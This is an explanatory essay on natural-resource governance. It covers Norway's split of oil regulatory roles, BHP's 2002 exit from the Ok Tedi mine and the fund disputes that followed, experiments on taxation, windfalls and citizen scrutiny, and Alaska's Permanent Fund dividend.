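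Landowners also had few places to complain, because the same government licensed the mine, taxed it, owned part of it and commanded the police. At Ok Tedi, another mine in Papua New Guinea, the state was again both shareholder and regulator.

Giving ownership to a more local government can bring decisions closer to the people affected, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Bougainville's autonomous government has looked to a reopened Panguna mine to fund itself and has wanted a controlling share in it. When a proposed share transfer threatened that goal, Bougainville's president said he would cancel Bougainville Copper's exploration license, according to MINING.COM's *Ownership of Panguna copper-gold mine triggers fresh dispute*. He was prepared to use a regulatory power to protect his government's claim to ownership. That may have been sensible bargaining with the company, but residents who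 oppose the mine would have reason to doubt that the same government would ever cancel the license for them.

### Norway's division of roles

Norway shows that a government can own an oil company without letting it regulate itself. The government gave commercial work to a national company, Statoil (now Equinor), policy to a ministry, and technical oversight to the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate. *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, an early version of a study by Mark Thurber, David Hults and Patrick Heller, credits this arrangement with reducing conflicts of interest. Statoil could concentrate on business while other public bodies regulated it along with its competitors.

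Safety regulation became separate much later. The directorate handled both the development of oil resources and safety from 1972 until 2004, when the government created a new safety agency, as Havtil's *Global politics* recounts. The agency has used the name Havtil since 2024. The division of roles in the two countries looks like this:

| | Who handles the state's income or commercial interest? | Who manages the oil resource? | Who polices safety? |
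|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1982–2010 | MMS | MMS | MMS |
| United States, 2011–July 2026 | Revenue office | Ocean energy bureau | Safety bureau |
| United States, since July 2026 | Revenue office | Marine Minerals Administration | Marine Minerals Administration |
| Norway, 1972–2004 | Statoil | Petroleum Directorate | Petroleum Directorate |
| Norway, since 2004 | Statoil/Equinor | Petroleum Directorate, renamed Offshore Directorate | Havtil |

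The American arrangement since July 2026 therefore resembles the one Norway used for 32 years. Supporters of the merger could cite Norway's experience as evidence that one agency can manage both jobs, though critics could reply that Norway eventually separated them.

The separation still isn't complete, because Havtil answers to the Ministry of Energy, according to *Well integrity*, a presentation by one of its officials (Endresen, 2024). If Havtil wanted to stop production on a major field, it would answer to the same minister who is responsible for energy supply. Having separate agencies makes it more likely that a minister will hear both sides, but the minister can still put revenue first.

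*Norway's Evolving Champion*, a history of Statoil, attributes Norway's success to much more than the formal structure of the three bodies. A summary by PESD, the Stanford energy program that published the history, describes a messy political process in which the government was able to restrain Statoil at a few important moments. A country that copied the three bodies but was unwilling to restrain its oil company might benefit much less.

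### Where separation works

Development institutions have considered recommending that other oil producers adopt Norway's system, which separates policy, regulation and commercial operations. In *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'*, Thurber, Hults and Heller (2011) compared ten countries that manage oil in very different ways and found that a country can develop its oil successfully without this separation. Separation had worked in countries with both strong institutions and robust political competition.

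Strong institutions matter because each separate body needs competent staff. Suppose a country has twelve experienced petroleum engineers and divides them equally among a ministry, a national oil company and a regulator. None of the three may have enough people to check a complicated well design. The national company can probably pay more, so the regulator may soon lose its four engineers. Thurber and his colleagues concluded that countries short of expertise may do better to keep the functions together until they develop more.

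Political competition probably matters because it makes interference riskier, since opposition politicians have a reason to expose a minister who orders a regulator to ignore a leak. The researchers found that where a leader faces no serious challenge, a single body can often manage both commercial and regulatory work, although the arrangement may not survive a change in politics. The hardest cases were countries with strong political competition and weak institutions. The early version of the study gave the example of Nigeria, where no single authority could control the whole oil sector but separating its functions was also difficult. For such countries, the researchers recommended gradual improvements in technical and institutional capacity.

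Heller and Marcel's *Institutional Design in Low-Capacity Oil Hotspots* describes two common alternatives to an independent regulator, a ministry and the national oil company. An oil company that regulates itself has the most direct conflict of interest, but it may also employ nearly all the people who understand the wells.

These findings may not carry over to oversight, because Thurber and colleagues studied the oil sector's performance. A country can produce oil efficiently while villagers downstream have no way to stop a leak, and the early version of the study explicitly left human welfare aside. Their advice to keep functions together in weak states may therefore increase output without making anyone safer. In such countries, an outside monitor with its own money and the right to publish might add more than another government department. The United States has the institutions and political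 competition that separation seems to need, which would matter if the federal government owned shares in the AI companies it regulates, as under a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders. Even then, Congress would have to decide who could overrule the regulator, since the agencies could be separate on paper and still answer to the same cabinet secretary.

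## Ok Tedi: shares for a public fund, legal protection for the company

In February 2002 the mining company BHP gave away its 52 percent stake in Ok Tedi, a copper and gold mine in Papua New Guinea's Western Province. The shares went to a fund that would spend the dividends on the country's people. In return, the government promised not to pursue BHP over the mine's pollution. The government owned 30 percent of Ok Tedi, so, as at Panguna, it profited from a mine it also regulated.

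### The waste and the first lawsuit

The mine's designers planned a dam to hold the tailings, the finely ground rock left over from processing. According to *Ok Tedi Environmental Impacts*, an account by Ok Tedi Mining, which runs the mine, a landslide hit the dam site in 1984 while crews were building the foundations. The government approved temporary storage instead. When that filled up in 1986, the government let the company discharge tailings into creeks that feed the Ok Tedi and Fly rivers.

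UNEP/GRID-Geneva's *OK Tedi Mine* puts the discharge at 70 million tonnes of tailings and waste rock a year, spread along more than 1,000 kilometers of river. Critics often cite a lower figure of 80,000 tonnes a day, or about 29 million tonnes a year, which probably leaves out much of the waste rock. The sediment raised the riverbed, causing floods that smothered the forest. GRID-Arendal's *Ore production and waste generation at Ok Tedi Mine* reports that vegetation is dying across about 1,300 square kilometers and that the area could reach 2,040.

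In the 1990s, about 30,000 landowners sued BHP in the Australian state of Victoria. Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organization, recounts that BHP called the damage negligible during the case. Papua New Guinea's government tried to impose its own compensation package by law. According to Green Left's *Ok Tedi villagers force BHP back down*, BHP's lawyers had drafted the bill to derail the Australian case.

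BHP settled in June 1996, agreeing to spend up to $400 million on containing the tailings, pay landowners $110 million, and provide $40 million to move ten villages away from the worst pollution (probably in Australian dollars). The promise to contain the tailings mattered most for the river, but it was weak. Multinational Monitor pointed out that BHP had agreed only to submit its preferred method to a government inquiry and to use it if it proved feasible.

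The dumping continued, and BHP later acknowledged that the effects were far greater than it had predicted. Landowners went back to court in Victoria in 2000, so BHP was facing new lawsuits when it decided to leave.

### What BHP got for its shares

BHP first proposed closing the mine early. According to BHP (2002), this needed the approval of every shareholder, including the government, and the other shareholders refused. Prime Minister Mekere Morauta wanted to keep the mine open for its income. BHP said it was not prepared to keep operating the mine until the ore ran out.

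The two sides then negotiated BHP's exit. According to the Singapore High Court's *Independent State of Papua New Guinea v PNG Sustainable Development Program Ltd* (2019), a judgment in the later dispute over the fund, BHP gave up all its shares. In return, the state would release it from liability and indemnify it, guarantee not to prosecute it, and write these promises into law.

In December 2001, Papua New Guinea's National Parliament passed the *Mining (Ok Tedi Mine Continuation (Ninth Supplemental) Agreement) Act 2001*. Burton (2002), in *Government shields BHP-Billiton*, reports that parliament voted on the day the government introduced the bill. The Act prohibited the state and its agencies from taking or supporting proceedings against BHP over environmental claims related to the mine. It defined proceedings to include any inquiry or investigation, so the state gave up a way to find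 out what BHP had done as well as the power to punish it.

BHP's chief executive, Paul Anderson, said the aim was to protect shareholders from liabilities that arose after the company left. But the ban had no start date, so it also covered the years when BHP ran the mine. *Outrage At Png Attempt To Give BHP A Royal Farewell* (2001), by the Mineral Policy Institute and PNG NGO Environmental Watch Group, called the indemnity "a final gift" to the company.

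The fund also had to indemnify BHP against damages claims for pollution after the exit date. For example, if downstream villagers won $50 million from BHP for such pollution, BHP could recover the money from the fund, which existed to help people like them.

The gift cost BHP little at the time. The company had already taken a $148 million charge to write off its share of the mine's assets, and the money it offered the fund for the first three years was a loan. But the shares it gave away later earned well over $1 billion.

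The Act did add some safeguards. The company had to start paying into an account for the eventual cleanup, initially estimated at $150 million. Creditors could not seize this money, and it could also pay for inspections. Ekati's agreement did not set aside money for its watchdog in this way. BHP's exit agreement required the mine to keep dredging sediment from the lower Ok Tedi, at a cost of about $35 million a year.

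However, the Act also replaced the existing monitoring rules with ones the mine company had written. The Act's model community agreements describe these as rules with which the company, "in the opinion of its Board of Directors, can comply".

### What the villages signed

BHP's exit also depended on the villages. After company studies showed that the damage would be worse than expected, the government and the company spent about two years consulting the villages. In the resulting Community Mine Continuation Agreements, villages accepted further mining in return for payments.

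The agreements included predictions in plain language, among them that "There is more risk in continuing with the Mine than with closing it". Floods might cover up to 3,800 square kilometers, fish numbers would keep falling, and the river could take 50 years or more to return to its former level. The forecast may have been too optimistic. It put the maximum area of dying forest at 1,350 square kilometers, whereas Burton cites a report commissioned by BHP that warned of up to 2,000, though the two figures may measure different things.

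Under the model agreement for villages in the North Ok Tedi area, the villagers gave up far more than a non-opposition clause usually requires:

- They released BHP, the mine company and all its shareholders from every claim, even if the damage turned out to be worse than predicted.
- Those who had joined the 1996 settlement had to opt out of the new Australian lawsuit.
- If villagers broke the agreement, including a promise to cooperate with the mine's "uninterrupted operation", the company could delay some payments without interest.
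- If they stayed in the lawsuit and the court ordered a tailings pipeline, which the government then approved, the payments would end.
- If the damage exceeded the predictions, their only remedy was to discuss higher payments.

The fourth term made the villagers' income depend on the waste continuing to enter the river. Under the Act, a person who claimed to represent a village could bind everyone in it by signing, including children not yet born, even without the authority to sign. The Act also exempted the agreements from the country's law on the fairness of transactions.

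BHP reported in February 2002 that more than 95 percent of the affected communities had signed. One person could sign for a whole village, so this figure does not show how many villagers agreed. Many may have had good reasons to agree. The predictions were that closing the mine would reduce the damage but not prevent it, and villagers who had waited five years for BHP to contain the tailings might reasonably have preferred payments to another promise.

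### How the fund worked

The fund, PNG Sustainable Development Program Ltd, was a company in Singapore with no shareholders. One director was based in Singapore. BHP appointed three others and three Papua New Guinean state agencies appointed one each, but the villages along the river appointed none.

Its spending rules divided the dividends left after operating costs and other obligations. Two-thirds went into a long-term fund, which the company could spend over as much as 40 years after the mine closed. The rest paid for current projects, with one-third for Western Province and two-thirds for the country as a whole. If $90 million was left after costs, $60 million would go into the long-term fund, $10 million to projects in the province where the damage occurred, and $20 million to national projects.

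The state and BHP could veto changes to these rules and sue the fund for breaking them. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Independent State of Papua New Guinea v PNG Sustainable Development Program Ltd* (2020), the fund also had to send the state, BHP and the mine company an annual report and audited accounts. The rules did not require it to send anything to the villages.

By January 2011 a Canadian shareholder, Inmet, had left, and the fund's stake had grown to about 63 percent. The fund's assets were worth more than $1.33 billion when the litigation over it began. If all of that came from the two-thirds it had to save, the remaining third, for current projects, would have been about $665 million. This is a rough estimate, and investment earnings would make the true figure lower. The fund's subsidiaries included a microfinance bank, energy companies, a forestry company and a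 technical institute. London Mining Network's *The Ok Tedi mine in PNG* reprints one article that calls the fund the country's second-largest development partner and another that calls the arrangement its "biggest con".

The fund's stake gave it a vote on how the mine handled its waste. But like a community with a profit share, the fund had a conflict of interest, because at its original stake it would have borne 52 percent of the pre-tax cost of any improvement.

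### The takeover and the court cases

Peter O'Neill became prime minister after the 2012 election, and his government began investigating whether the fund was helping the people of Papua New Guinea. Many people also objected that a foreign company still helped choose the fund's directors. In October 2012 the directors changed the fund's constitution so that BHP's three appointees would choose their own successors. The chairman, Ross Garnaut, stepped down that month, and Price reports in *'A sad day for PNG'* that the government's campaign had forced him to resign. Mekere Morauta, who had been prime minister when BHP negotiated its exit, replaced him.

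*PNG Sustainable Development Program to exit Ok Tedi* (Howes 2013) reports that the fund agreed in June 2013 to negotiate its departure from the mine. The talks failed. On September 18, Parliament passed the *Mining (Ok Tedi Tenth Supplemental Agreement) Act 2013*, which cancelled the fund's shares and issued the same number of new ones to the state. The prime minister, on the cabinet's advice, could decide whether to pay any compensation. The Act also gave the state power to restructure the fund so that its money would benefit only Western Province. This would have corrected a weakness in the original rules, which sent most current spending outside the province.

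The same law voided the promises not to sue BHP. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *PNG government takes control of Ok Tedi mine, repeals laws protecting BHP* describes a companion bill that made BHP liable for the damage again. But the 2013 Act did not cover releases from liability for the mine company, which the state now owned entirely, so villagers still could not sue the company that was discharging the waste. The Act also left the fund's indemnity of BHP in place, so BHP might still try to recover some of the damages from the fund.

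The fund's members responded by deleting the state agencies' right to appoint directors, and in March 2014 they gave themselves the power to appoint and remove those directors. The state sued in Singapore, arguing that an oral agreement from 2001 gave it and BHP lasting control over the fund.

The High Court rejected this in 2019 and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2020. The judges found it implausible that parties with so many lawyers would have left such important terms unwritten. A banker who mediated the 2001 talks testified that the parties had considered protecting the rules on appointing directors, but "they chose not to". Those rules could therefore be changed, unlike the spending rules. The appeal judges admitted that the state's case had "some intuitive attraction", because there seemed to be few checks on the directors.

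Representatives of communities that the pollution had harmed also failed when they claimed the fund's money, by then $1.48 billion according to The Legal 500, a directory of law firms. Rahmat Lim's *Singapore Court of Appeal finds that company set up to promote sustainable* (2023) explains that the court dismissed the claim in 2022 because the fund owed these communities no fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act in their interests). Although the fund had lost its shares, it kept its savings, and neither the government nor the villages could remove its directors.

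### The mine today

The mine still discharges tailings into the river after removing sulfides that could form acid, according to Ok Tedi Mining's *Tailings management*. The state now owns 67 percent of the mine and Western Province owns 33 percent. Of that 33 percent, the villages hold 21 through two companies and the provincial government holds 12, according to NBC PNG's *Ok Tedi signs historic 4th Community Mine Continuation Agreement*.

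Ok Tedi Mining paid an interim dividend of 450 million kina for the first half of 2026. The villages' share would be about 95 million kina, or some 600,000 kina for each of the 158 villages if the holding companies passed all of it on. In 2025, Prime Minister James Marape admitted that the mine's wealth had not yet brought tangible improvements to the province, according to One PNG's *PNG PM Marape Says Ok Tedi Wealth Yet to Improve People’s Lives* (2025).

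In November 2025 the villages finished signing new agreements covering 2026 to 2033, although a court case over a 2012 extension continues. In June 2026 Marape said the mine would operate until 2085 instead of closing in 2029, and that the province's share would rise to about 40 percent (NBC PNG's *PM Marape announces major benefit boost and 56-year extension for Ok Tedi* (2026)). The people of the province will receive more money, but mine waste will also enter their rivers for decades longer.

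In August 2026, people on social media blamed the mine for skin conditions that women along the Fly River had developed. According to *Ok Tedi Responds to Health Concerns Raised on Social Media* (Jimal, 2026), the company replied that doctors had not established the cause and that it would work with health authorities to investigate. The company may be right, but villagers have good reason to want an investigator who does not depend on the mine.

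The four questions show how the bargain changed oversight:

| | Before 2002 | 2002–2013 | Since 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get information? | The state could investigate BHP | The company had to share its monitoring results with villages; the state could not investigate BHP over pollution | The state can investigate BHP again |
| Who can object? | Landowners could sue BHP in Australia | Villages that signed had given up their claims | Villagers can sue BHP, but the 2013 Act left their releases of the mine company in place |
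| Who can compel or stop? | The state, or possibly an Australian court | The state, under rules the company wrote | The state |
| Does that body depend on the payer? | The state did; the court did not | Yes, the state owned 30 percent | Yes, the state owns 67 percent |

The biggest loss was the Australian court, the only body in the table that could order changes without losing money from the mine. The villages gained a right to monitoring results but little power to act on them.

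### Did the public get a good deal?

The fund's defenders can point to more than $1 billion in public savings, as well as the payments, jobs and taxes that closing the mine early would have ended. Early closure would also have left villagers with years of flooding and far less money to cope with it. The fund had to save two-thirds of its income, which kept much of the money for people who would live beside the river after the mine closed.

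This defense assumes that the mine would otherwise have closed, but BHP could not close it without the government's consent. BHP might instead have sold its shares to another company, or stayed and kept the profits while the lawsuits continued. Compared with those outcomes, the fund still benefited the public, which received dividends that would have gone to private shareholders.

Critics argue that a company has a reason to prevent damage it expects to pay for, and that the deal removed that reason. Liability had not stopped the dumping before 2002, so the immunity can't explain all of the damage that followed. But lawsuits had forced BHP to pay compensation, and the harm to its finances and reputation had made it the only shareholder that wanted to close the mine. The deal replaced BHP with a fund that needed the mine's dividends.

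BHP could have transferred its shares without receiving legal immunity. It could have remained liable for waste from the years it ran the mine, and the new owners could have taken responsibility for waste produced after that. BHP might have refused these terms, but it wanted to leave and could not shut the mine by itself, so the government had more bargaining power than it seemed to have when Parliament passed the law in a day.

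## What payments do to citizens' scrutiny of government

The Ok Tedi deal took legal powers away from the state and the villages, but it did not require other citizens of Papua New Guinea to stop watching how officials spent the mine's money. Many political scientists think windfall revenue, which is public income from sources other than taxing citizens, such as royalties, aid or dividends on donated shares, reduces this scrutiny even without a contract. A government that lives on windfall revenue can ignore people whose money it doesn't need, and people who pay little tax have less reason to ask where the money went.

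If this is right, even a benefit-sharing deal with no gag clause could weaken oversight, because people would lose interest in using their right to object.

### Why taxes might make people watchful

Part of this windfall thesis is that a ruler who needs taxes has to deal with people who can hide their income or riot, and may offer them a say in government in return for paying. Scholars have explained the rise of parliaments in early modern Europe this way, and have blamed oil money for the lack of parliaments in parts of the Middle East.

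The other part concerns citizens. *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler 2012) collects several reasons why paying taxes might prompt them to scrutinize government. People mind losing money they have held more than missing out on money they never had, so $100 stolen from their taxes may anger them more than $100 stolen from oil revenue. They may also feel they have more leverage over a government that depends on their taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross argues that what matters is how much tax people pay for the public services they get.

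Suppose two governments each have $1,000 to spend per resident, and officials in both waste $300. Residents of the first country pay $800 in tax and get $700 worth of services, so they lose $100. Residents of the second pay $100, because oil covers the rest, and get the same $700 worth. They still gain $600, so they may tolerate the waste.

Some economists think taxpayers are simply better informed. People who pay tax have some idea of what the government collects, whereas few people know what it earns from oil, so officials can steal more of the oil money before anyone notices. If this explanation is right, publishing an oil-funded government's accounts should help a great deal, but if untaxed citizens don't care, few of them will read the accounts.

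### Oil and democracy across countries

The best-known evidence for the windfall thesis comes from comparisons between countries. Ross's 2004 study found that countries moved toward democracy when taxes rose relative to spending, which fits the argument about price. Ross's 2013 review of the wider literature, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption.

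Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to favor authoritarian rule. They avoided relying on comparisons between countries because countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil. Causation could also run the other way, since a dictatorship that ruins its other industries will end up depending on oil.

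Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis and replied that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s but not about the years since. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. During the 1970s, many producing governments took over their oil fields and began to receive the money directly. On this account, a study that starts in 1800 mixes more than 150 years in which oil had little effect with a few decades in which it had a large one.

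The reply is persuasive about timing, and it narrows the claim by implying that oil wealth does political harm only when the government controls the money. But comparing a country with itself over time reveals little about countries that have had both oil and authoritarian rule since independence, the cases that inspired the thesis.

Even if Ross is right, the cross-country evidence doesn't show that citizens stopped scrutinizing their governments. A dictator with oil money can also hire more police and pay off rivals, which would keep the regime in place however closely people watched it.

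### A pretend tax in Indonesia

*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) tested the claim about citizens directly with an experiment in Blora, a poor farming district of Java that has oil and gas and gets most of its budget from the central government. In the three months before a 2010 election for district head, canvassers visited 1,863 randomly chosen adults in 93 villages to talk about the district's budget.

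Each participant earned a small sum for taking part and divided it among household expenses, to make it feel more like their own money. Those Paler randomly assigned to the tax group earned 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40), then handed 4,000 to the district as a pretend tax. The canvasser added 6,000 from another source to make 10,000, which stood for the district's income per person. People in the windfall group earned 10,000 and kept all of it. The canvasser then laid out a separate 10,000 and explained that 8,000 of it came from central transfers, natural resources and other windfalls.

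Everyone ended up with 10,000 rupiah and looked at a district budget of the same size, so only the apparent source of the district's money differed.

In the tax group, 81 percent wanted to learn more about how the district spent its budget, compared with 76 percent in the windfall group. Paler also gave everyone a postcard on which they could say that they were satisfied with the district government or that they wanted it to do better. To return it, they had to walk to a mailbox, typically about ten minutes away. The tax made no difference to how many people returned the postcard, 78 percent in one group and 79 percent in the other.

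Half the participants in each group, again chosen at random, also learned how the district had spent its money. About 30 percent of the budget had gone to programs and services for citizens, but participants had guessed about 55 percent. The information changed their opinions far more than the tax did. The share who thought their leaders were doing worse than expected rose from 34 percent to 78 percent. Willingness to monitor the budget rose about as much in the windfall group, which had paid nothing, as in the tax group (7 points and 8 points).

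Among people who had not seen the spending figures, those who had paid the tax were more likely to use their postcard to demand better government. The tax made no detectable difference among people who had seen the figures. Paying tax may therefore matter most where people know little about what their government does.

The experience of paying doesn't seem to have had much effect. When Paler offered the tax group a gamble, they didn't behave as if they were trying to win back a loss. But they thought about 38 percent of the district's revenue came from taxes, compared with 10 percent in the windfall group. They were also slightly more likely to say that the budget money belonged to citizens and that the budget was relevant to their daily lives. Paler concludes that the tax group's response came mostly from a feeling of ownership.

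The experiment probably understates the effect of real taxation, because the tax was tiny and the researchers had given people the money only minutes earlier. The windfall group wasn't really untaxed either, since 93 percent of households in the sample had paid some tax the previous year. On the other hand, the effects may fade, since most of them appeared in answers people gave on the spot. According to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications, a later team reanalyzed the original data and reproduced seven of the eight claims it checked. That confirms most of the calculations, but testing whether the result holds elsewhere would take similar experiments in other places.

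### Taxes, oil and aid in Ghana and Uganda

In experiments reported in *On Revenues and Accountability* (2018), de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues gave large, representative samples in Ghana and Uganda a chance to act on how the government spent money from taxes, oil or aid. About half signed petitions and donated money to have the spending scrutinized. They were no more likely to do so for taxes than for oil or aid, according to *Taxation without Representation?*, another version of the paper. In a separate set of six experiments, de la Cuesta and Milner found no evidence that aid makes citizens demand more accountability than oil does.

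*Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* suggests that taxes in these countries may be too well hidden to make people scrutinize their government. Much of the tax people pay is value-added tax, which sellers include in the price. People in both countries also felt strongly that all public money was theirs, including oil and aid revenue.

De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Owning It*, then studied the feeling of ownership itself. In Kampala, Uganda, 1,032 people played citizens in a game where a leader divided 10 units between the leader's own salary and the citizen. Before seeing the split, citizens named the least they would accept. If the leader gave less, the citizen paid 1 unit to punish the leader, who lost 4. Citizens faced a different leader each round, so punishing a stingy one never earned them anything, and they did it for the satisfaction.

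In the tax version, citizens earned 10 units and paid 5 in tax, which the researchers doubled to create the leader's fund. In the windfall versions, citizens earned 5 units and the fund came from oil, aid or an unspecified grant. Taxpayers demanded about 0.4 units more from the leader, a modest difference given an average demand of around 5.

In other versions nobody paid tax, but researchers told some citizens that 5 of the 10 units in the oil or aid fund were their own share. These citizens also raised their demands by about 0.4 units, although they never held the money. Telling citizens only that oil money is meant to belong to all Ugandans had no significant effect. People seem to respond to a personal share of a definite size but not to a general statement about public wealth.

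A survey of 2,514 Ugandans in 11 districts then tested this outside the laboratory. Some respondents learned how much aid or oil money the government had received over ten years, and how much their own village and household would have received from an equal split. Interviewers asked them to plan how they would have spent their household's share. Afterward, all respondents could direct a donation to an anti-corruption group instead of a health charity, send an anonymous message to an official, or pay for text messages about government spending.

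Among heads of household, the focus of the analysis, the exercise raised felt ownership of the money by about a third of a standard deviation. But action rose by only 0.04 standard deviations for aid and 0.02 for oil, too little to distinguish from chance. Among people who had little faith in their own political influence, it rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, a borderline significant result. It fell slightly among the more confident, but that change was also within the range of chance. De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest that hearing about huge sums may dishearten people enough to offset the effect of feeling like owners.

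The researchers put more weight on another result. In every experiment, people who felt more strongly that the money was theirs demanded more from leaders, and the researchers estimate that the exercise increased action to the extent that it increased this feeling. That estimate is weaker than it looks because they could randomly choose who did the exercise but not who came to feel like an owner. For example, someone who follows politics closely may both feel that public money is theirs and enjoy sending messages to officials.

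### Why the experiments disagree

Paler found that a tax made people more interested in monitoring the government, while the national studies in Ghana and Uganda found that taxes made no difference. One reason is that Paler's participants watched their own money go onto the board, whereas a Ugandan buying soap may not notice the value-added tax. The Kampala game supports this explanation, because its tax was easy to see and raised people's demands.

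Another reason is that people differ in how strongly they already feel that windfalls belong to them. If Ghanaians feel they own the country's oil, a tax would add little to their sense of ownership. Even in Blora, where the windfall group believed that 80 percent of the district's income came from windfalls, 77 percent of the group said the money belonged to citizens.

The results are also more consistent than they first appear. The clearest effect in Paler's study was on whether people said they wanted to learn more, which takes no effort. When participation took effort, the tax did not increase it in Blora, and tax revenue did not lead to more participation than oil or aid revenue in Ghana and Uganda.

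These experiments count against the simple version of the thesis, that untaxed citizens don't care what happens to public money. People care about money they regard as theirs, which can include royalties, but getting them to act on that concern is harder.

### More money for mayors in Brazil

A windfall can weaken citizens' control of government even when they care as much as ever, because it also changes what politicians can get away with. Brazil's federal government gives municipalities grants that rise in steps at fixed population thresholds. If the grant jumps at 10,000 residents, for example, towns of 9,950 and 10,050 are probably alike in everything but their budgets. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013) compared towns on either side of these thresholds and found that larger transfers increased observed corruption and lowered the average education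 of candidates for mayor. Incumbents also became more likely to win re-election, according to Todesco's *More Transfers, More Corruption*, a summary from the researchers' university.

Their explanation assumes that voters judge a mayor by results without knowing the size of the budget. Suppose voters expect $900,000 worth of services and the town has $1 million. The mayor can steal $100,000 without disappointing anyone. If the transfer grows by $200,000 and voters' expectations don't change, the mayor can steal $300,000, or steal $200,000 and impress voters with an extra $100,000 of services. The job then becomes more attractive to dishonest people, which would explain the weaker candidates.

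This is better evidence than the cross-country comparisons, because a town doesn't choose which side of a threshold it falls on. It concerns transfers from a central government, but royalties that arrive in a local treasury have the same features. Residents may still be better off with the money. VoxEU's *The political resource curse* acknowledges that larger transfers may have improved public services, and cites a study that found better educational results, but argues that this came with a general deterioration in local government.

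If the problem is that voters lack information, informing them should help, and Paler cites evidence that it does. After Brazil published audits of its municipalities, corrupt mayors became less likely to win re-election.

### Who learns about the money

After a large discovery of natural gas in Mozambique, Armand, Coutts and colleagues ran a campaign to spread information about it and tested how the effects depended on who was informed (*Does Information Break the Political Resource Curse?*, 2020). In some communities only local leaders received the information, while in others the campaign also reached citizens and involved them in public discussions. The sample included 2,065 heads of household, according to Benevit's *What explains the low development in countries with natural resources?*.

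Informing citizens increased local mobilization and reduced violence. Informing only the leaders increased elite capture, in which a few powerful people take benefits meant for everyone, and encouraged the leaders to seek the money for themselves. In a policy brief on the experiment, 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programs, recommends that information campaigns reach citizens as well as leaders.

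The finding supports Spiller and colleagues' warning about secret agreements, because a confidential IBA leaves most residents without information their leaders have, as in the Mozambican villages where only leaders were informed.

Paler's dissertation includes a study of 212 villages in Aceh, Indonesia, which received aid grants of different sizes after a civil war. Where former fighters were strong and on bad terms with civilians, they were more likely to take a larger grant for themselves. But civilians in those villages were not measurably worse off than civilians elsewhere.

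### Publishing what companies pay

The main international effort to inform citizens is the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which began in 2003 and has more than 50 member countries. Companies report what they paid the government, the government reports what it received, and an independent party compares the two sets of figures before the country publishes them. If oil companies say they paid $50 million and the treasury recorded only $42 million, someone has to explain the $8 million difference. Representatives of government, companies and civil society jointly run the process in each country.

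Joining is voluntary for governments. Some countries where mining and oil companies are based, including Canada and the members of the European Union, instead require the companies to publish what they pay to governments anywhere in the world. The US Congress ordered similar disclosure in 2010, but a court struck down the regulator's first rule and Congress canceled the second, so companies did not begin filing until 2024.

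There is little good evidence that these schemes have made citizens more watchful. Countries choose to join EITI, often because reformers are in office or lenders are pressing them, so any later improvement may have the same cause as the decision to join. Studies disagree about whether membership reduces corruption. Mandatory disclosure avoids part of this problem, because a producing country can't opt out of a Canadian law. But that law only requires companies to publish the figures online, and someone in the producing country still has to find and use them.

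The experiments give some idea of what to expect from payment reports, which cover the money coming in. The Ugandan survey gave people this kind of information in an unusually personal form, down to the amount per household, but on average they did not take more action. In Blora, the information that changed minds was about spending, and it let people compare what they had received with what they expected. In Mozambique, the campaign that mobilized citizens also gave them a chance to discuss the news with their neighbors.

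A list of payments is therefore probably most useful to people who already have a reason and a place to use it. A journalist can use it to catch a ministry that has under-reported its income, and a community entitled to a royalty can use it to check what a company owes. Christensen's study of African mines suggests that transparency may also prevent some protests.

### The Alaska Permanent Fund

Alaska is a useful case because it has relied on oil revenue for decades while remaining a democracy, and it pays part of the proceeds to each resident in cash. The state abolished its personal income tax in 1980, as the oil revenue arrived. A constitutional amendment that voters approved in 1976 requires at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The legislature may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal.

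By 2026 Alaska's Permanent Fund had grown to $91.9 billion. It sent $3.8 billion to the state's general fund that year, about two-thirds of the revenue that lawmakers can spend as they choose, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Because this money is investment income, it is close to a pure windfall for the government.

Since 1982 the state has also paid an annual dividend to every eligible resident, including children. For most of that time a formula tied the amount to the fund's earnings. Since 2017 lawmakers have set it in budget negotiations, as Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702* (2024) explains. Recent payments have varied a great deal:

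| Year | Dividend per person | State election year? |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 | Yes |
| 2023 | $1,312 | No |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Yes |
| 2025 | $1,000 | No |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Yes |

Alaska's dividend payments in 2022, 2024 and 2026 include one-time energy relief. Juneau Empire's *This year’s official Permanent Fund dividend* described the 2022 payment as one of the highest in the state's history. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists $200 of that year's $1,200 payment as energy relief. Nearly 600,000 people qualified for the 2026 payment, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

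The Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that since 2020, Alaska's lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. Politicians evidently believe that voters notice the amount. It is less clear that this counts as accountability, since a payment that grows before each election can reward voters for overlooking everything else the government does.

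In Alaska, debates over the size of the dividend are also debates over the whole state budget. In 2025 Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed about $3,900 per person, but lawmakers approved $1,000, the smallest dividend in the state's history after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The approved dividend was expected to cost $685 million, while the governor's would have cost about $2.7 billion, more than the state's education and health departments combined.

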